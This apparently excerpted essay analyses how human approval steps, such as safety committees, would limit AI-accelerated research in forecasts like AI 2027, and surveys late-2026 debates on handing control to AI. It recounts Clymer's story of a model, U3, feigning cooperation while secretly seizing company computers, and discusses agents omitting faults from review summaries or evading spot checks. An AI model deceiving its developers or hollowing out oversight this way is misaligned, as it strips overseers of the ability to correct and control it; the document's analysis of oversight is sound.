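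In the first stage, AI makes coding about 100 times as fast, but research only five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the difference to waiting for experiments, discussing the results and choosing what to do next. They therefore count some human time while people are still choosing the experiments.

The largest gain in the fivefold figure, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from moving chips between projects. When coding is slow, one team can't make good use of all the company's chips, because the chips would sit idle while the team writes its next experiment. With instant coding, the company can give all its chips to the most important project for a while. But somebody has to decide which project that is, and OpenAI's leaders ranked projects only every month or two in 2025. A company that kept to that schedule would miss much of this gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland include no time for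 these decisions.

AI 2027 says that at the second stage "all the labor is automated." It supports the 25-fold speed-up partly with Forethought's interviews about an imagined company that had no people left to approve anything.

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the objection from Amdahl's law by arguing that AI can also change which work is necessary. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, AI could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments. They also expect AI-generated data to ease the bottleneck of collecting data from people.

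This is a good reply for steps that depend on ability. A company that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, and AI feedback has already replaced many human labels. The reply is less convincing for approvals, because choosing better experiments doesn't make a committee meet sooner. *Takeoff Forecast* doesn't discuss safety sign-offs or permission to use a new model. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the companion forecast of when the first stage will arrive, explicitly assumes "no government or self-imposed slowdown".

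Leaving out release reviews makes sense, since OpenBrain does its research with unreleased models. Leaving out reviews before internal use is harder to justify, because the outcome of the story itself depends on the committee's vote on internal use.

### Adding a week of approval to each model

Suppose a committee needs one week to approve each new model, and all research on the next one stops in the meantime. With one approval per stage, this adds little time to the scenario. The three simulated gaps last about 16, 16 and 8 weeks, so the extra week lengthens them by 6%, 6% and 12%, and the whole takeoff takes 43 weeks instead of 40.

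But a company may well build many models within each stage. Suppose instead that every model contains half a year of software research at the speed of people working alone. At a speed-up of *m*, building one takes 26/*m* weeks, and the approval adds one more:

actual speed-up = 26 / (26/*m* + 1)

| Speed-up without the approval | Time to build a model | Share of each cycle spent waiting | Actual speed-up |
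|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 days | 16% | 4.2 |
| 25 | 7 days | 49% | 12.7 |
| 250 | 17 hours | 91% | 23.6 |
| 2,000 | 2 hours | 99% | 25.7 |

The same week that barely slows a company at the start becomes the main limit on its speed once the AI is 25 times as fast. However much faster the AI gets after that, the actual speed-up stays below 26-fold.

The company can raise this limit by asking for approval less often. If each model contains five years of research instead of half a year, the limit rises from 26 to 260, but the committee has the same week to judge a change ten times as large. A fixed approval time may therefore slow progress and also lead to bigger jumps between models, which are harder to review.

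Letting the previous model continue the research would also help at first. If the old model works half as fast as the new one, the company loses only half a week. At a speed-up of 250, though, the old model would finish the next model in a day and a half, before the committee had finished reviewing the current one.

Training time may limit the speed-up more than the approval does. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on much of OpenBrain's hardware. If every model took that long, training alone would keep the speed-up below 8.7 in the half-year example, and adding the committee's week would lower that limit to 6.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by having OpenBrain update its models continuously. Agent-2's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, change every day. With continuous updates, there is no obvious moment for a committee to give approval, and somebody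 has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

A week's wait also seems like a bigger loss to the people waiting, because at a speed-up of 50 it means forgoing almost a year of progress at the old pace. With DeepCent two months behind, it also uses up about a ninth of OpenBrain's lead. So the committee would be under the most pressure to skip the review when the AI was changing fastest.

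### Lambert's brakes and a commenter's reply

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that speed-ups as large as those in *AI 2027* are very unlikely. He thinks research could accelerate that much only if writing code and using chips efficiently were the only difficulties. In his experience, researchers make progress by looking through data, building intuition and sometimes starting a large training run on a hunch. For example, his team found that a small set of AI-written instructions unexpectedly improved a model's maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that an AI trained to raise a score would make many like it. After OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o's flattery, he also doubts that AI supervision can detect problems with a model's personality.

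Lambert also doesn't expect companies to give automated researchers "free rein to billions of dollars of compute", because chips are so scarce. Most chips go to improvements that people already expect to work. He thinks people and AI will do research together for at least a few years.

A commenter on the Interconnects post, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, points out that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research. Automated coding gives only a fivefold speed-up, and the 25-fold figure requires AI that matches the best researchers at everything, including work with data. *AI 2027* also assumes that people alone would need about five years to get from automated coding to that level. The commenter considers three to ten years reasonable, since the field went from AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to GPT-4 in about ten, but would lower the fivefold speed-up to about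 threefold.

The commenter argues that fast AI researchers would soon save more computing power than their research used, by speeding up the fall in the cost of running models. That cost was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year for a model of a given quality. The argument is strong if the returns are as high as the commenter expects, because executives would then have good reason to give the AI researchers the chips. They would still need convincing evidence of those returns first, which an early experiment with a small share of the chips might provide.

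Lambert answered that he rejects the fivefold figure and that "Rest is downstream". He thinks faster research comes from more computing power rather than from more able researchers. His prediction that there would be no obvious acceleration now looks wrong, because METR measured one at Anthropic. His view about computing power has held up better, since Tadepalli attributes a large part of that acceleration to extra computing power for research.

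Neither of them discusses safety approvals. Their argument is about whether AI can do the job and whether the company will pay for it. A committee like OpenBrain's could still stop an AI that met both conditions.

### The forecasts since, and 2026 as it happened

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' forecasts were already later than the story's dates. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people at most work, but their medians were later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He lengthened his timelines slightly further in May 2025, according to notes on AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before coding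 was fully automated.

In a later update, AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It also began accounting for the time needed to train a model before its developers can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. A fixed training time affects the forecast in the same way as the committee's week. The group's forecasts are still conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate human delay.

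By November 2026, the comparison had become more favourable to the scenario. Mowshowitz says the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, METR's measure covers all progress, while the scenario's covers only software. METR's figures imply that AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If bigger training runs still supply half of the old pace, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. The scenario's speed-up is twofold just before January 2027 and threefold in that month, so Anthropic was perhaps three months ahead in October. METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could also have been several months behind.

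Companies have restricted models and paused training earlier than in AI 2027. OpenBrain first withholds a model from the public in January 2027, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nobody in the story seriously considers a pause until September 2027, but OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 without a government committee. Those pauses gave up much less progress than OpenBrain's would have. When AI doubles the pace of research, a two-week pause loses about four weeks of progress at the old rate. At Agent-4's speed it would lose nearly two years, and no company has yet had to decide whether to give up that much.

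## Human control in other accounts of fast and slow takeoff

Few forecasts of fast AI progress include anything like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. These forecasters mostly treat people as slow researchers whom AI will replace, and write little about people whose permission it needs. Writers who expect slower change discuss permission much more, but usually in hospitals and government offices rather than AI companies.

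### The last tenth of a researcher's job

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, predicts in part II of *Situational Awareness* (2024), "From AGI to Superintelligence", that AI companies will run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, increasing efficiency about 100,000-fold.

He considers several bottlenecks and thinks a shortage of chips for experiments is the most important. People come into his list as the ones who do whatever AI can't do yet. Until AI can do the whole job, he expects human researchers to "remain a major bottleneck", and he gives a rough timetable for their disappearance:

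| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Almost replace an engineer, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of AI research | 3 or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 or more |

METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, 1.9, falls within the first range, though it includes gains from bigger training runs.

By Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times as fast while people still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed. When research goes three times as fast, that tenth takes up 30% of each cycle. To speed up research by much more than ten times, a company has to automate the last tenth or do without it. Aschenbrenner guesses that these last tasks will delay full automation by only a couple of years.

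One of Aschenbrenner's examples is a human approval that saves computing power. An intern at a leading AI company told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. Aschenbrenner expects AI to get better at these predictions by learning from millions of experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. If so, giving this decision to AI would save the researcher's time and ease the shortage of chips.

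Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objects that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that academics also lack the companies' unpublished knowledge, and that many of them work on other problems. These explanations for the academics' small contribution have little to do with human approvals.

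None of his bottlenecks is a requirement for human approval, such as a safety review between one model and the next. He does expect rules to keep human lawyers and doctors in their jobs for a while, and he expects competition to remove such barriers in military production.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a company might do only one or two large training runs during the fastest year, because each now takes months. If the whole 100,000-fold gain were split equally between two runs, each new model would be a 316-fold improvement, compared with about 3.2-fold if it were split among ten. Fewer runs would require fewer approvals, but people would have to judge a bigger jump each time, a prospect Aschenbrenner finds "kind of scary".

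### Warnings that a company ignores

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, tells the story of U3, a model that rapidly automates research inside the company that built it. Staff worry about U3's goals and can't follow its internal reasoning, but the company largely ignores them because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 pretends to cooperate while secretly gaining control of the company's computers.

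The company loses control in two stages. In the first, it ignores the warnings, but its leaders could still stop U3. They might be more willing to hold a safety review if it were quicker, because they would lose less of their lead. Once U3 controls the computers, a review of any length is useless, because the reviewers' evidence comes from systems that U3 can alter.

The story shows how this could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are evidence against the first stage, since the company stopped despite heavy competition. However, OpenAI acted after agents had visibly broken into other organisations' systems, and U3 gives its developers no such obvious reason to pause.

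Competition gives even people who would like to wait a reason to hurry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own.

### Steps that intelligence doesn't remove

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is optimistic about what powerful AI could do, but it also lists limits that more intelligence can't simply overcome: the speed at which cells and animals grow, data that don't exist yet, systems too complex to predict, human laws and preferences, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not to remove them altogether.

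Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is the same tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner expects in AI research, but Amodei's forecast has to include time for clinical trials. He thinks trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients, but finding out whether it is safe after five years would still take five years.

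In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and need evidence that a system is safe. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect people to keep control through ordinary methods such as audits and monitoring, and overseeing AI to become a growing part of many jobs. Companies have a commercial reason to keep these checks, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

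That reason is stronger for a bank's customer service than for an AI company's research. A bank quickly hears from angry customers, but a research agent that subtly damages a safety test may cause no visible loss for months. Narayanan seems to recognise that AI research may be an exception. In a talk published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as from recursive self-improvement.

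### Too few people to do the safety work

Some people want AI to take over human steps for safety reasons. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the most frightening scenarios combine fast AI labour on capabilities with safety work that still depends on "slow, scarce humans". If he is right, keeping people in charge of every safety experiment would make the problem worse, unless little safety work was needed.

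Suppose a company needs 100 person-years of safety research before it can trust its next model. With 50 researchers, that takes two years. If agents can build the model in six months, the company has to wait another 18 months, hire 150 more researchers, or let AI do most of the safety research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will choose the last option once AI can improve itself.

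Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants AI to do the monitoring while people stay in control. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his view that well-behaved AI systems would stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the present path instead leads to a quick loss of control. Avoiding that would require limiting how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to do it.

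Governments could also prepare by removing delays that serve little purpose. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucracy that makes advanced AI tools needlessly hard to use in government, and building AI tools to improve collective decisions. Cutting bureaucracy early would give officials time to decide which checks to keep, whereas under pressure they might drop useful ones too.

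| Account | Human step | What happens to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Choosing and supervising experiments | AI takes it over by about 2028 | AI does it better |
| Clymer | Acting on safety warnings | The company ignores it, then U3 bypasses it | Competition, then deception |
| Amodei's 2024 essay | Clinical trials and legal limits | People keep them but shorten some | Biology and law |
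| Knight First Amendment Institute | Approving AI for dangerous uses | People keep it | Safety rules and the cost of mistakes |
| Carlsmith's essay | Safety research | People delegate much of it | Too few researchers |
| Barak's proposal | Control of powerful AI | People keep it and delegate the monitoring | Safety |
| Forethought | Permission to use AI in government | Officials shorten it in advance | Lack of time later |

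Most of the disagreement in the table arises because the accounts look at different steps. Aschenbrenner could be right about experiments and Narayanan and Kapoor right about hospitals. In that case, AI companies would build very capable systems long before most organisations used them fully.

### How an approval becomes a formality

A company can keep requiring human approval long after the approver has stopped being able to judge what they are approving. Suppose a manager spends one hour reviewing each new model. At first, that is enough time to read all the test results. Later, agents run so many tests that reading the results would take 1,000 hours, so an agent writes a summary that takes an hour to read. The company still needs the manager's signature and the review still takes an hour, but a manager who distrusted the summary could read only a thousandth of the results in that time.

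From then on, the manager can refuse a model only for problems that the summary mentions. Suppose 5 of 100 requests have a serious fault. If the summaries mention four of the faults, the manager refuses those four requests and approves the fifth. If the summaries mention none, the manager approves all 100. This can happen without any deception by the agent, which may have missed the faults or thought them too minor to include.

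The approval rate doesn't reveal the problem, because a manager who approves everything may be supervising either an agent that makes no mistakes or one whose mistakes never appear in the summary.

There are good reasons to expect approvals to go this way. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that giving research to AI may seem fine at first, which makes it easy to become complacent, and that people are already not very good at catching errors in models' output. The agent's good record also makes each refusal harder to defend. If a manager delays a model for a week because of a vague worry, the model will usually turn out to have been good, as might have happened if OpenAI's testers had delayed earlier versions of GPT-4o.

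Outside reviewers can have the same trouble. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators working inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A review can also come too late. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations itself, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but a test run after training plainly cannot catch an incident while it is happening during training.

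The opposing argument is that people routinely approve things based on summaries. Instead of reading every invoice, a company's directors rely on managers' reports and on auditors, who can inspect the invoices and don't work for those managers. An AI company could likewise have a different model, or a person, search the original results for reasons to refuse approval.

Carlsmith argues more broadly for optimism, comparing much of alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He also expects market pressure to help solve the problem of evaluating AI's work in those fields, since many customers will need to know whether the work is good. He makes an exception for AI systems that specifically sabotage safety research, and he is less confident about research that depends more on philosophical argument than on experiments.

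The approver needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent asking for approval, such as spot checks. If a reviewer compares one summary in 20 with the original results, they have only a 5% chance of catching a single omission, but if the agent leaves out something important in 40 summaries, they have an 87% chance of catching at least one. A company can also test the manager directly by planting faulty requests and counting how many the manager refuses.

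These checks work less well against an agent that can recognise them. They also take people's time, which a company in a hurry may find easiest to cut. Whether approvals become formalities will probably depend on how quickly mistakes show up. A manager learns to check more carefully when an agent's bad decision crashes a training run the next morning, but may never find out that a decision slightly changed the next model's goals.

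### What a good record can prove

People can also openly delegate a decision to AI because they have come to trust it. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) says supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less.

This works for driving because there are millions of trips to count. If an AI makes *n* independent decisions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, because a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all *n*. Showing that fewer than one decision in 1,000 goes badly wrong therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a failure. Cars can provide that many in a day, but a company that approves 12 new models a year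 would need 250 years.

Agents could earn trust this way for small decisions, such as whether to restart a crashed experiment. The track record for approving a much more capable model would be short and would come mostly from weaker models. A company that delegates that approval has to rely on something else, such as an understanding of how the AI works.

### The argument of November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the transformation of society will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by AI's capabilities.

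That claim is about what happens after a company has built a capable model, so it doesn't show that human steps will slow down AI research itself. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials may hold back new drugs, then ask how to make the trials faster. They criticise both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent.

In AI research, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, because METR measured mostly well-specified tasks. But the rejections only show what agents couldn't do at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. If agents start passing,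 people will no longer be needed for their ability in that part of research.

A more prominent debate that month was about whether people should keep making decisions even if AI would make better ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already given a lecture on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the main force in society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published the lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

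After Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

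Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might come to lead scientific research, and that "ordering humans" would be part of the job. That would reverse the current arrangement, where researchers choose the experiments and agents run them.

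Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI finish tasks such as designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

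At a conference that month, Altman had used the same phrase, "terrible idea", to describe a gradual handover, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore say much the same thing about who should govern. Some observers doubt that Amodei means it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence.

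In his reply, Amodei wrote that companies may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control them or adapt. He wants meaningful human supervision to remain. Yet Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and OpenAI is still aiming for an automated AI researcher.

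In the quoted statements, Amodei, Altman and Wang do not specify which research decisions people must make, what evidence they should see, or how long they may take. Without those details, a company could promise human control and still let human approval become a formality. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, gave a reason to expect this, writing that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organisations end up bringing it about faster, whatever their original goals.
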